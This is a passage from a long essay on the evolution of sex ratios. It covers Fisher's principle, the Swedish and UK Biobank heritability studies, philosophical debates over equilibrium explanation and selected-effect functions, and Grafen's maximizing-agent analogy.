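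This slight advantage also does not reliably lead to a uniform strategy in a small population, because genetic drift, too, grows stronger as a population shrinks, at about the same rate as the penalty. And the advantage depends on what the other mothers are doing. If five of ten mothers have only sons and five have only daughters, an all-sons mother who switches to an even split raises her score from 2 to 2.02. But because there are now fewer males, the four remaining all-sons mothers score 2.22, more than she does.

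Orzack and Hines compared such effects mathematically and found that those for and against a uniform strategy are of the same order in the population size, so neither can be said to predominate. They then simulated finite populations and found that a single strategy took over much less often than earlier work had reported. The outcome depended on population size, the type of competition and the initial strategies. Selection can therefore favour balanced mothers in a finite population, but it is not safe to assume that a real population consists of them.

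### Whether human parents inherit a tendency towards sons or daughters

Family records can help show which kind of population humans have. In 2020 Brendan Zietsch and colleagues used Swedish population records to test whether people inherit a tendency to have sons or daughters. If they did, siblings would often share the tendency, and cousins would be the same sex slightly more often than chance. The researchers compared 14,015,421 pairs of cousins and found no such excess. They estimated the *heritability* of the sex ratio, the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences, at 0.00058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.00076 to 0.00196. They concluded that Fisher's principle was untenable as an explanation of the human sex ratio, because selection cannot act on differences that nobody inherits.

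Orzack and Hardy (2021), in *Does the lack of heritability of human sex ratios require a rethink*, accepted the Swedish measurement but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. Selection needs inherited variation to move a population towards the equilibrium, but that variation need not remain once the population is there. If every parent has a genotype that produces sons and daughters equally, the population is at Fisher's equilibrium and the tendency is inherited, but its heritability is zero because the parents do not differ. A population in which half the parents have genes for only sons and half for only daughters is also at the equilibrium, but heritability is as high as it can be. Lehtonen (2021), in *Fisher's principle remains a plausible explanation for human sex ratio evolution*, also defended the principle against the Swedish result.

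Zietsch and colleagues had proposed a simpler explanation. Roughly half of a man's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, so an even ratio at conception follows from how cells divide. Orzack and Hardy agree that this explains how the ratio comes about in each family, but say it doesn't explain why the mechanism evolved. Selection may have favoured fair division of the chromosomes for other reasons, or the XY system may itself be a result of selection for equal numbers. Either could have happened long before there were humans, perhaps when mammals or primates first evolved, though Orzack and Hardy do not claim to know whether it did.

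The two sides also disagree about whether past selection should have left some variation behind. Zietsch and colleagues simulated evolution under Fisher's principle and replied that it does not remove existing heritable variation. We would expect this from neutrality in a large population, where selection at the equilibrium neither preserves nor removes differences that cancel out. Drift removes some differences and mutation supplies new ones. A complete absence of variation therefore suggests that mutations affecting the ratio are rare, perhaps because the XY system allows few of them. This would make it hard for Fisher's process to operate in humans now, but we could infer little from it about how the XY system evolved.

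A third possibility is that the variation exists but researchers have not been able to detect it. *In search of the genetic variants of human sex ratio at birth* (Song and Zhang, 2024) points out that the sexes of a person's one, two or three children give only a very rough indication of an underlying tendency. Song and Zhang simulated a population in which this tendency was as heritable as height and had a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The tendency itself had a heritability of 0.43, but an estimate based on the sexes of children gave only about 0.0007. The estimate was so low because the sex of a single child is largely random, with a variance of 0.25, which is 400 times the tendency's variance of 0.000625 (0.025²).

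Song and Zhang then searched the UK Biobank, a database of genetic and health records from about half a million British volunteers. Because it does not record the sexes of participants' children, they instead counted the brothers and sisters of 431,735 participants, a total of 873,715 full siblings. They found one variant linked to the sex ratio, on chromosome 10. People with one copy of the variant had 1,517 brothers and 1,700 sisters, so 47.2% of their siblings were male, compared with 52.0% for people without it. Only one in 400 copies of chromosome 10 carries the variant. Neighbouring variants, usually inherited with it, showed no similar link, and Song and Zhang warn that the finding could be spurious. They could not check it in a second group because that group's data did not include the variant.

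The latest reply, *No Evidence of Genetic Basis to Variation in Human Offspring Sex Ratio* by Harper, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, including Zietsch (2026), corrects an important error by Song and Zhang. They had calculated that the Swedish study would have had less than a 0.1% chance of detecting even a common variant that changed the chance of a son by ten percentage points. But they used the strict threshold for testing millions of variants, and the Swedish study made only one test. With the ordinary threshold, the chance is 90%. The study could therefore have detected common variants with large effects, but would still have missed rare ones like the variant on chromosome 10.

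Harper and colleagues also re-examined Song and Zhang's simulations of 800,000 years of human evolution, in which the best ratio shifted from 50% to 52.4% sons. Fisher's process moved the population at least halfway to the new ratio, while leaving heritability as low as the British data suggest, in only three of the 40 combinations of mutation rate and mutation size. This makes recent adaptation of the human ratio look unlikely, although nobody knows which combination is closest to reality. The simulations do not test Orzack and Hardy's suggestion that the adaptation happened in much earlier mammals.

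They also argue, less persuasively, that the rare variant on chromosome 10 does not fit Fisher's process, which should keep variants at intermediate frequencies. This would be right if a population contained only an all-sons type and an all-daughters type, because selection would favour whichever became scarce. But with many variants, selection holds only their combined effect at the equilibrium, so any one of them can become rare.

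### Same-sex siblings and the wish for a mixed family

A study published in 2025 seemed to show that parents differ in their chance of having a boy. Siwen Wang and colleagues analysed 146,064 pregnancies of 58,007 American women who had at least two children, as Neuroscience News reported in *Study Reveals Biological Bias in Baby Boy or Girl Odds*. A model in which each family has its own probability of having a boy fitted the data better than one in which all families share the same probability. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Biological sex at birth isn’t random, study finds*, the senior author, Jorge Chavarro, advises parents of two or three girls that their next child is more likely than not to be another girl.

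But parents know the sexes of their children when they decide whether to have another. In these data, 42.6% of families with two children of the same sex went on to have a third, compared with 35.4% of families with a boy and a girl. *Sex at birth could well be a biological coin toss* (Lok and Schnitzer, 2025) shows that this difference is enough to produce the apparent bias. If every birth is a fair coin toss, about 500 of 1,000 two-child families have children of the same sex. About 213 of those families have a third child, as do 177 of the 500 mixed families. Of these 390 families, about 107 have three children of the same sex, which is 27%, compared with the 25% expected from three fair coin tosses.

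Lok and Schnitzer used the proportion of boys and the parents' decisions in the data to predict that the first three children would be the same sex in 27.43% of families with at least three children. The observed figure was 27.51%. Wang and colleagues had tried to remove the effect of parents' decisions by leaving out each woman's last child, but this makes the distortion larger. In the example, the two older children are the same sex in 213 of the 390 families, or 55%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

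A better test is to look at the next child in families that went on to have another. After two or more boys and no girls, the next child was a boy 51.5% of the time, almost the same as the overall 51.6%. After two or more girls and no boys, the next child was a girl 48.9% of the time, and the difference from the overall 48.4% was well within chance. An earlier Danish study of 815,891 children, *Natural variation in the human sex ratio* (1999), also found that the sexes of earlier children had no independent effect on the sex of the next.

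In *A science journalist sent me an email*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) rejected the 2025 study's claim that a family with three boys has a 61% chance of a fourth boy. Population studies usually find differences of less than half a percentage point between groups of parents, and Gelman argues that small studies reporting large effects have mostly picked up noise. Distinguishing a half-point difference from chance would require roughly 80,000 births in each group.

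This evidence puts humans much closer to the uniform population than to the split or varied ones, and most parents seem to have nearly the same odds of having a son. Under the statistical model behind the Swedish estimate, even the top of the confidence interval corresponds to inherited differences with a standard deviation of just under two percentage points, compared with 28 points in the varied population. The population's even sex ratio could not have established that parents' odds are so similar. The similarity probably results from how men produce sperm, which requires no preference in either parent.

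There may be rare exceptions. Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and Reisinger (2026), in *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, searched Utah family records for lineages with an excess of one sex. They found one that has had twice as many boys as girls for seven generations (Callaway 2026, *Is a ‘selfish gene’ making a Utah family have twice as many*). The researchers attribute this to a gene that is passed to more than its expected share of offspring. Such a gene can spread even when it pushes the population away from equal numbers of each sex, as in Hamilton's example of a mutation on the Y chromosome. It would therefore not be one of the neutral variants that Fisher's equilibrium allows.

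## Whether an equilibrium explains a trait or gives it a function

Fisher's argument explains why a population has equal numbers of sons and daughters, though it does not predict how many sons a particular mother will have. Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used it as the main example of an explanation that does not depend on history. Most explanations of an event describe how it came about. If a house burned down because a candle fell on a curtain, someone who doesn't know about the candle can't explain the fire. Fisher's argument doesn't require knowing the population's past sex ratios, because the population would have reached 1:1 from almost any starting point.

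Suppose mothers of one inherited type have 30% sons, mothers of another type have 70%, and the shares of the two types change in proportion to their fitness. A population that starts with 34% sons has 49% after twenty generations, and one that starts with 66% has 51%. Both continue towards 50%. An observer who arrives later can't tell from the ratio whether the population started above or below 50%, but can still explain why the ratio is now close to 50%.

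The exceptions are starting points from which selection cannot move the population. If every mother belongs to the 30% type, for example, the ratio stays at 30%. Sober calls an equilibrium global if a population reaches it from every other starting point, and local if it does so only from a limited range. The narrower that range, the more of the population's history the explanation has to include. A ball released anywhere on the rim of a basin rolls to the bottom, but to explain why it lies in a particular hollow of an egg box, we need to know roughly where it started.

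Fisher's explanation also depends on whether its assumptions hold. In *What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, Sober notes that biologists' models have an if/then form. They show what follows from assumptions such as random mating, but not where in nature those assumptions hold. So we can use Fisher's argument to explain a sex ratio without knowing the starting ratio, but we need to know that the selection it describes occurred. If the XY system evolved for unrelated reasons, for example, Fisher's argument predicts the human ratio correctly without explaining it.

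Even where it applies, Fisher's argument explains the population's sex ratio, but not the sexes of any one mother's offspring. A seal that has borne three sons could have borne three daughters, and the colony would still have ended up close to 1:1. Sober made a related point in 1984 with an analogy that Helgeson (2020) discusses. If a teacher admits only children who read at a certain level, this explains why Sally is in the classroom, but not why she reads at that level. Sober argues that selection likewise explains which kinds of individuals make up a population, but not why a particular individual has its traits.

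Some philosophers disagree and think selection can help explain an individual's traits. But Fisher's equilibrium gives little support to their view, because when the sexes are equal in number, selection favours no mix of sons and daughters over any other.

### Whether the explanation identifies a cause

Sober concluded that equilibrium explanations are not causal. A causal explanation would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to its present state. Fisher's argument covers many possible routes to that state but doesn't show which one the population took.

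Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, replies that Sober looked for the cause in facts that are too specific. The cause of today's ratio is that the population was never all male or all female. The exact ratio in the year 1000 is not a cause, since a different ratio then would have led to the same result.

Fisher's argument doesn't mention this cause, but Skow thinks the argument answers a second question, namely why the cause was enough to produce equal numbers. He separates the two questions with an example in which Jill throws a rock at a window, Joan catches the rock, and the window stays intact. Joan's catch is a reason why the window stayed intact. Jill's throw is a reason why the catch mattered, but nobody would say the window stayed intact because Jill threw a rock at it.

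This rescues the claim that only causes explain events, but the cause it identifies is uninformative. *Poecilips gedeanus*, the bark beetle with very few males, has never been all male or all female either. It differs from a species with equal numbers of males and females in how its young find mates, which on Skow's account belongs to the answer to the second question. Skow accepts that nobody would believe the answer to the first question without an answer to the second.

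Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* offers a different defence. It concedes that an explanation need not trace the actual course of events, but still requires some information about the causal factors at work. Fisher's explanation provides this because it describes how selection favours the scarcer sex. Without that information, we would know only that populations somehow end up at 1:1 from many starting points, which explains very little.

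The sex ratio a population settles at would change if the resources needed to raise a son relative to a daughter changed, but not if the population started from a different ratio. On theories that identify causes by what would happen if someone intervened, the relative resources needed are therefore a cause of the ratio. Pendergraft reports that James Woodward, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, counts Sober's example as causal.

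*Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice, 2013) defends the non-causal view on other grounds, arguing that many models of optimal traits are too idealized to accurately represent the causes at work in real populations. Fisher's argument is also idealized. For instance, it assumes an unlimited population and so leaves out genetic drift. But it keeps the advantage of the scarcer sex, which moves the ratio, so the causal reading seems better here. On either reading, the explanation depends on how many grandchildren different mothers have and does not require any mother to want grandchildren.

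### Hawks, Doves and the function of aggression

A claim about function is closer to the language of goals, because it is about what a trait is for. The *selected-effect function* of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, gives the example of cactus spines, whose function is to deter herbivores because selection favoured spiny cacti for that effect. The cactus does not have to want anything for its spines to have this function, and the function of one trait is not enough to give the whole organism a goal.

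The theory has two further advantages. It separates functions from side effects. An insect's mating display attracts predators as well as mates, but its function is to attract mates. The theory also makes sense of how biologists use functions to explain why traits exist. When they say that zebra stripes deter biting flies, they usually mean that this is why zebras have stripes.

In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* (2022), Christie, Brusse and colleagues argued that functions explain traits only in simple cases. If flies always prefer unstriped animals, stripes spread among zebras because they reduce bites, and the function gives the right explanation. But if flies evolve to specialize on whichever pattern is most common, stripes protect zebras only while the pattern is rare. The selected effect theory still gives stripes the function of reducing bites,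 although the real explanation is that a rare pattern protects its bearer.

The Hawk-Dove game shows the same difficulty with numbers. Let the contested resource be worth V and an injury cost C, where C is larger than V. Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning, so they average (V − C)/2. If a share p of the population plays Hawk, the expected payoffs are

Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

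The two are equal when p = V/C. With the values used earlier, V = 2 and C = 4, this is one half. If an injury costs 8 instead, the share of Hawks falls to a quarter:

| Share of Hawks | Payoff to a Hawk | Payoff to a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Hawks do better than Doves when Hawks make up less than 25% of the population and worse when they make up more, so selection moves the share of Hawks towards 25%.

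Gouldian finches in northern Australia appear to play a game of this kind. Red-headed birds produce more testosterone and drive black-headed birds away from the tree cavities where both nest. But the more red-headed birds there are, the more time and energy they spend fighting each other, which leaves less for their young. Black-headed birds fight less and raise more successful broods. In the wild there are about three black-headed birds for every red-headed one.

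On the selected-effect theory, the function of the red-headed birds' high testosterone is to defeat rivals for nesting cavities. Christie and colleagues do not dispute this, but they deny that this function explains the trait. It doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds are red-headed, or why red-headed birds haven't entirely replaced black-headed ones. It is even a poor explanation of why any red-headed birds exist. In biologists' model of these finches, red-headed birds can breed fairly well among black-headed ones, but a population of only red-headed birds may collapse.

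Okasha replies that a function is only ever part of an explanation. Even in the simplest cases, a full explanation must include the ancestral population, the genetics and the available alternatives. The theory requires only that someone who knew the whole evolutionary history could work out the function from it. Nobody could work out the history from the function, but the theory doesn't require that. If red-headed birds had driven out all the others, for example, their testosterone would have had the same function but a different history.

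Christie and colleagues had anticipated an answer of this sort and thought it would count too many effects as functions. Doctors have long used the sound of the heart to save lives, so heart sounds may have made some small contribution to human survival. If any such contribution is enough, making a noise becomes a function of the heart. Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, asks why a trait's selected effect alone should determine its function if many factors are necessary to explain how common the trait is. The philosopher Kingsbury, by contrast, accepts that any degree of selection is enough for a function and thinks Christie and colleagues misdescribe what the theory is meant to do.

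One answer to Dewey is that the factors explain different things. The costs of fighting and the parenting of black-headed birds help to determine how many red-headed birds there are. Testosterone helps a red-headed bird win nest sites, and without that benefit nothing would offset the trait's costs. This is a reason to single out the selected effect when we ask what the trait is for. But Christie and colleagues are right that the function doesn't explain the one-to-three ratio.

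They also describe a population in which the theory seems to give the trait no function. Suppose red-headed birds settle an empty territory and a few black-headed birds arrive later. The share of red-headed birds falls from 100% to the equilibrium, so selection never favours high testosterone as the share falls. Okasha answers that selection can also maintain a trait that it did not spread. Once the population is at equilibrium, high testosterone persists because it wins nest sites, and selection would soon remove it if it stopped winning them.

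Okasha proposes that the theory holds wherever frequency-dependent selection reaches a stable equilibrium at which every individual's strategy is a best response to the rest of the population. At 25% Hawks, both Hawk and Dove are best responses because neither type would gain by switching, but at 10% Hawks, only Hawk is.

### Inherited probabilities and single acts

The proposal runs into a difficulty that Okasha himself raises when individuals follow a mixed strategy. Suppose that every animal inherits a tendency to play Hawk in a quarter of its contests. We can say what playing Hawk is for, since a Hawk that meets a Dove gets the whole resource without a fight. But the animal inherits only the probability of playing Hawk, and playing Hawk with probability one quarter has no obvious effect apart from the effects of the acts themselves.

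This matters because philosophers usually define a selected-effect function as something the trait did in the organism's own ancestors. In the game, each animal has a single parent. If each animal also had only one contest in its life, about one in eighteen would have ten ancestors in a row who played Dove. If such an animal played Hawk, its act could have no function under the usual definition.

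Okasha's solution is to look at the whole ancestral population instead of the direct line of descent. Some animals in that population did play Hawk and benefited from it. Biologists also need to look at the whole population for traits that appear only in certain conditions. Young water fleas of some *Daphnia* species grow small teeth on the neck when they detect chemicals from predators, and these teeth reduce the risk of being eaten. An individual may grow them even if none of its ancestors encountered the chemicals.

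Okasha does not discuss sex ratios in this paper, so what follows extends the argument. Take a large population in which every mother has a 50% chance of a son at each birth. Her offspring inherit that chance, but her grandchildren come from the sons and daughters she actually has. We can therefore ask separately about the function of producing a son and that of producing sons half the time.

Producing a son is a good candidate for a function, and it avoids the problem of missing ancestors because every animal has a father, whose own mother produced a son. The relevant effect is that a son gives his mother grandchildren. Selection favoured producing sons over daughters whenever males were scarce. If sons stopped fathering young, selection would stop maintaining any tendency to produce them.

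When males were scarce, selection favoured mothers who produced more sons because those sons gave them more grandchildren. Selection did not favour them for bringing the population closer to 1:1, so balancing the population is a side effect rather than a function, just as attracting predators is a side effect of an insect's mating display.

Producing equal numbers of sons and daughters is a weaker candidate for having a function. In a population with 40% sons, mothers who split evenly do better than average because they have more sons than other mothers. In a population with 60% sons, they do better because they have more daughters. Either way, the benefit comes from the additional children of the scarcer sex, not from the even split itself. Once the sexes are equally common, a mother in a large population does no better with an even split than with any other. The selected-effect theory can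 thus give a function to producing sons and to producing daughters, but not to the even split, which people often take to be the trait that Fisher explained.

In some other mixtures, the proportion itself has an effect that selection can favour. Christie and colleagues describe a plant whose seeds die if they germinate in a drought year. If all its seeds germinate the year after it sheds them, one drought kills them all, but if half wait another year, some survive. No single seed can spread the risk this way.

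Hamilton's example of two females who lay their eggs in the same place is another case. If a quarter of one female's offspring are sons, the other does best with the same ratio, so selection favours the proportion itself. Okasha remarks that mixtures have effects only through the acts they contain, "if at all". That fits Fisher's case and the Hawk-Dove game better than it fits these two cases.

The difficulty also disappears when a strategy ties each act to a circumstance. Okasha considers a signalling game with two possible states. A sender observes which state holds and sends one of two signals, and a receiver responds with one of two actions. Both benefit if the action suits the state. At the stable equilibrium, the sender uses a different signal for each state, and the receiver responds with the action that suits it. Each signal then has the function of prompting one action, and the sender's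 whole rule has the function of prompting the right action in either state. Unlike a fixed probability of playing Hawk, the rule achieves something the sender could not achieve by always sending the same signal.

### Populations that never settle

Selection need not bring a population to a stable equilibrium and keep it there, though the argument so far has assumed that it does. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. Suppose a player gets 2 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If everyone plays each action a third of the time, every strategy earns 1 on average. A mutant that always plays Rock also earns 1, both against the others and against its own kind, so it can become more common by chance. Once it has, Paper does better than Scissors and spreads. The spread of Paper then favours Scissors, which in turn favours Rock. The population cycles, as AI models that train against each other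 sometimes do.

Okasha argues that selection in such a population does not produce adaptation, because at every point in the cycle most individuals are playing something other than a best response. This holds when the three strategies are almost equally common, since usually only one of them is a best response and only about a third of the population plays it. But it isn't true at every point of a wider cycle, as this example shows:

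| Strategy | Share of population | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 35% | 0.45 |
| Paper | 60% | 1.30 |
| Scissors | 5% | 1.25 |

Here Paper is the best response, and 60% of the population plays it. Scissors is not a best response, but it is still spreading because it earns more than the population average of 1. Throughout the cycle, at least some individuals are not playing a best response, so the population never meets Okasha's condition.

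Side-blotched lizards in California provide a real example. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that the males come in three inherited types, which differ in throat colour:

- Orange-throated males are very aggressive and defend large territories.
- Blue-throated males are less aggressive and defend smaller ones.
- Yellow-throated males look like females and have no territory, but try to mate on the territories of others.

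Orange does better than blue, blue does better than yellow, and yellow does better than orange. Sinervo and Lively found that the frequencies of the three types rose and fell periodically, and none took over.

The selected-effect theory implies that the orange males' aggression has a function, since selection has at times favoured it for a particular effect, such as access to a territory with many females. Okasha thinks this is the wrong result. When orange is in decline, its current frequency reflects effects that cause selection to act against it, so the supposed function doesn't explain why the trait is as common as it is. We could require that a trait also be beneficial now, but then the aggression would gain and lose its function during each cycle.

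Okasha's case against these functions is weaker than it looks. It rests partly on the claim that most of the lizards are always using a strategy that selection is acting against, but the table shows that this need not be true of a population in such a cycle. Okasha's answer about the finches also seems to apply to the lizards. If orange males' aggression stopped winning them access to females, orange would lose the advantage that brings it back whenever blue is common. A defender of the theory could say that selection maintains the aggression over the whole cycle, although not at every moment. The aggression would then have its function because of its longer history, and we could not infer from that function that an orange male alive today is doing the best he can.

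Selection can also fail to produce best responses even when a population stops changing for a while. Okasha describes models in which selection drives a population towards a trait value that minimises individual fitness, so that mutants on either side do better. As the mutants spread, they change the conditions that favoured them, and selection may push the population back to the same value. An observer who saw only that the population kept returning there might wrongly conclude that the trait was the best available. Nobody knows how often real populations do this.

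## Grafen's case for treating the individual as a maximizing agent

A function belongs to a single trait, but the mother in the popular version of Fisher's argument is a whole animal with one aim. Biologists who study behaviour often likewise suppose that an animal acts as if it were trying to maximize its fitness, then work out what it should do and check whether it does. Many population geneticists doubt that the theory of natural selection justifies this supposition. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen proposed a way to justify it mathematically.

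The *maximizing-agent analogy* treats an organism as if it chose its traits to maximize a quantity such as fitness. Grafen called his project Formal Darwinism because he aimed to express mathematically Darwin's central argument that inheritance and unequal reproduction can produce the appearance of design.

### Two kinds of model and four links between them

The first kind of model describes how gene frequencies change. Grafen uses an equation that George Price published in 1970, which in its simplest form is

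Δp = Cov(pᵢ, wᵢ/w̄)

Here pᵢ is the frequency of a gene within individual i, wᵢ is the number of i's eggs or sperm that contribute to the next generation, and w̄ is the average of wᵢ across individuals. The change in the gene's overall frequency, Δp, is the covariance between pᵢ and wᵢ/w̄, which is i's reproduction relative to the average. Suppose four individuals reproduce by copying themselves. Two carry a gene and leave three offspring each, and two lack it and leave one each. The gene's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.75, an increase of 0.25, which equals the covariance.

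The second kind of model, an *optimization programme*, comes from economics. It consists of an agent, a set X of options, and a *maximand*, which is the quantity g(x) that the agent is to make as large as possible. One of Grafen's examples is an animal that feeds in one patch after another and has to settle how long to stay in each. Suppose a bird needs two minutes to fly from one bush to the next and has three options:

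| Minutes at each bush | Berries found | Minutes including flight | Berries per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 3.3 |

If the quantity to be maximized is berries per minute, the solution is two minutes. The programme contains no genes, generations or population. Grafen (2008) points out in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* that a biologist can write down such a problem without claiming that any animal solves it.

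Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, proved four links between the two kinds of model. There is *scope for selection* if some possible gene would change in expected frequency. There is *potential for selection* if some option in X would spread once a few individuals had it. In the proof, the quantity to be maximized is an individual's expected reproduction relative to the population average. To illustrate the links, suppose the birds reproduce in proportion to their feeding rates.

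- If every individual has a best option, there is neither scope nor potential for selection. This is so when all the birds stay two minutes.
- If all individuals do equally well but none has a best option, there is potential for selection but no scope. This is so when some birds stay one minute and the rest stay four, since a bird that stayed two would do better.
- If individuals do unequally well, there is scope for selection, and each gene's expected change is its covariance with the maximand: E[Δp] = Cov(pᵢ, g(xᵢ)).
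- If there is neither scope nor potential for selection, every individual has a best option: g(xᵢ) ≥ g(x) for every x in X.

Grafen concedes that these links will look like truisms to anyone who already thinks of selection as optimization, but they are useful because the proof does not assume that view. The proof also holds however many genes affect a trait and however they interact, and the quantity being maximized is the same for every trait. Grafen therefore expects an animal's liver, heart and brain to work together as if they had a common goal.

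The proof assumes that there is no mutation, that parents pass on their genes fairly, and that no individual's traits affect how much another reproduces. It also assumes that all individuals face the same problem. Lightning may kill some and spare others, for example, but each must have the same chance of being struck.

### What "as if" leaves out

By the fourth link, organisms in a population without scope or potential for selection behave as if they were following a statistics textbook's advice on making decisions under uncertainty. The claim is that what organisms do matches what a calculation recommends, so it could be true of a cactus with the right number of spines. Paternotte (2020) likewise argues in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* that the analogy does not presuppose elaborate cognitive abilities, only that selection may have shaped organisms to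 act as if they were striving for something. The analogy is therefore shorthand for what traits evolved to do and does not imply that a seal has any inner representation of grandchildren.

Grafen defends the language of motives. Evolutionary biologists can hardly avoid words such as "selfish" and "conflict", and Grafen thinks that tying these words to an explicit maximand guards against anthropomorphism better than trying not to use them. But the strength of this safeguard depends on the proof that the maximand fits the case being studied.

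### How far the project covers sex ratios

In 1999 Grafen stated the aim of a unified theory whose special cases would include sex ratio theory and the theory of evolutionarily stable strategies. Grafen also wrote that Fisher had used the maximizing-agent analogy in discussing the sex ratio, with reproductive value as the quantity being maximized. Fisher did compare parents by the reproductive value they gain from their parental expenditure, but he did not describe any parent as maximizing anything in the central sentences of his argument.

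The 2002 proof does not cover sex ratios. The quantity maximized is the number of eggs or sperm an individual contributes to the next generation, so a mother of ten sons does exactly as well as a mother of ten daughters. The difference between them appears only in how many grandchildren they have. The proof also excludes cases where one individual's traits affect another's reproduction, but the value of a son depends on how many sons other mothers have.

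Grafen published two extensions in 2006. One allows offspring to belong to different classes, such as male and female, and uses reproductive value to weigh them. The other allows social behaviour. In 2008 Grafen still described combining them as future work. The philosopher Jonathan Birch writes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that the extension to social behaviour kept the assumption that a trait's success does not depend on its frequency, and calls removing it "largely unfinished business". The project had therefore produced a way to value sons and daughters, but not a single proof that covers both sexes and the effect of other mothers' families.

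Separately from this project, Grafen and the biologist Jacobus Boomsma used maximization to predict sex ratios in ants, bees and wasps. In their 1991 model, the workers, not the mother, maximize their *inclusive fitness*, which counts effects on relatives' reproduction in proportion to relatedness. The model assumes that workers control how the colony divides its resources between males and young queens, and can detect how closely they are related to each.

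Workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers only if the queen mated once. If she mated with two males who fathered equal shares of her daughters, the workers are twice as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers (0.5 against 0.25). Suppose the population as a whole invests 2.5 times as much in females as in males. Workers then gain more from each unit they invest in females if their queen mated once, and in males if she mated twice, so the model predicts that workers will specialize in the sex that gives them the larger gain.

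The best sex ratio for the workers differs from the best one for the queen, so Helms and colleagues modelled selection on both. Biologists need to know who controls a colony's sex ratio before they can predict it by maximization, and they cannot work that out from the maximization itself.

### A mother at Fisher's equilibrium

We can still try the analogy on Fisher's case without a general proof. Birch reports that Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested handling frequency dependence by treating the present make-up of the population as part of the environment that all individuals share. For a mother in a large population, this means holding the population's share of sons fixed. Her options are then the possible shares of sons in her own family, and her maximand is the fitness formula w.

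| Sons in the population | Best option for a mother | Her score w |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | All sons | 2.5 |
| 50% | Any mix of sons and daughters | 2 |
| 60% | All daughters | 2.5 |

The analogy gives a definite answer about the sex ratio of a mother's family only away from equilibrium. At equilibrium all options tie, so every mother maximizes, whatever the sex ratio of her family. Grafen's links allow for this, since he notes that individuals may take different options if several are equally good. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, likewise allows that where there are ties, an organism at equilibrium has one of the best phenotypes rather than the single best.

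The word "maximizes" can mean very little here, as an example shows. Suppose half the mothers inherit a tendency to have 20% sons and the other half a tendency to have 60%, so that 40% of all offspring are male. The first type has a fitness of 1.83 and the second 2.17. A mother who had only sons would have a fitness of 2.5, higher than either type. If the shares of the two types change in proportion to fitness, the second type makes up 54% of mothers a generation later and eventually 75%. Half the offspring are then male, and every mother has a fitness of 2.

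Every mother now counts as a maximizer, including those with 20% sons, who did worst at the start. Neither type has changed its behaviour, and producing 20% sons is now one of the best options only because the population has changed.

One of the examples in Grafen's 1999 paper has almost the same mathematics. Each generation of an asexual species meets either wet or dry weather, with equal chances. A parent puts a share a of her effort into offspring that survive only in wet weather and the rest into offspring that survive only in dry weather. If the population as a whole puts a share A into the wet-weather kind, her expected success relative to others is

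½ × [a/A + (1 − a)/(1 − A)]

This is half of Fisher's formula, with weather in place of sex. When A is one half, her score is 1 whatever she does. Grafen applied this to parents who choose at random between two lopsided divisions, such as 30:70 and 70:30, and concluded that selection favors neither them nor parents who always divide their effort evenly. His example shows that bet-hedging, in which a parent makes her number of surviving offspring less variable, does not always benefit her, although biologists had thought it did.

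The parallel with Fisher's case is limited, because inherited tendencies that give parents equal scores on the maximand can differ in their chances of persisting. A tendency to produce only wet-weather offspring would die out in the first dry generation, although a parent who has it scores as well as any other. A tendency to bear only sons would not die out this way, because every generation contains females for the sons to mate with.

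### Whether selection leads to maximizing individuals

Most of Grafen's critics are concerned less with ties than with whether selection brings populations to a point where every individual has a best option. Birch tests this with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the gene resist the disease, whereas people with two copies have severe anaemia. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of surviving to have children is 90% with no copy, 100% with one copy and 10% with two. The gene's frequency then settles at 10%:

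| Copies of the gene | Share of births | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 90% |
| One | 18% | 100% |
| Two | 1% | 10% |

This equilibrium is stable, but only 18% of people are born with the best available phenotype. Selection cannot spread it to everyone, because parents with one copy of the allele each also have children with none and children with two.

Conversely, if everyone in a population had exactly one copy of the gene, all would have the best phenotype, so there would be neither scope nor potential for selection. Yet in the next generation a quarter would have no copy and a quarter would have two, and selection would start to reduce the gene's frequency from 50% towards 10%. Birch concludes that a population can be at a stable equilibrium while there is still scope and potential for selection, and can lack both without being at a stable equilibrium.

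Grafen discussed both cases before Birch did, and the links hold in both. At the stable equilibrium there is still scope for selection in Grafen's sense, because a gene that gave everyone resistance without anaemia would spread if it arose, even if nobody carries it yet. In Birch's more sympathetic reading, Grafen has defined an unusual kind of equilibrium, at which every individual has a best phenotype. This definition leaves open whether evolution tends to reach such equilibria.

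Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, object that Grafen's links between selection and optimality would still hold if genetic obstacles kept most organisms from their best options. The links therefore cannot justify the assumption that real animals come close to maximizing fitness. Only the success of the research that relies on that assumption could justify it. Grafen's own view is close to this, since he wrote in 2008 that the results do not directly state when we should expect a population of optimal individuals.

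Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory", which Birch also discusses, is an attempt to close this gap. An evolving population, like a streetcar, may make several temporary stops that depend on genetic details before reaching a final stop, where every individual plays a best response. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop, which the population could leave if a mutation gave resistance without anaemia. But a population reaches the final stop only if the right mutations occur and the environment stays the same for long enough. Even then, the final stop in Fisher's case is only a ratio for the whole population, which many different mixes of mothers can produce.

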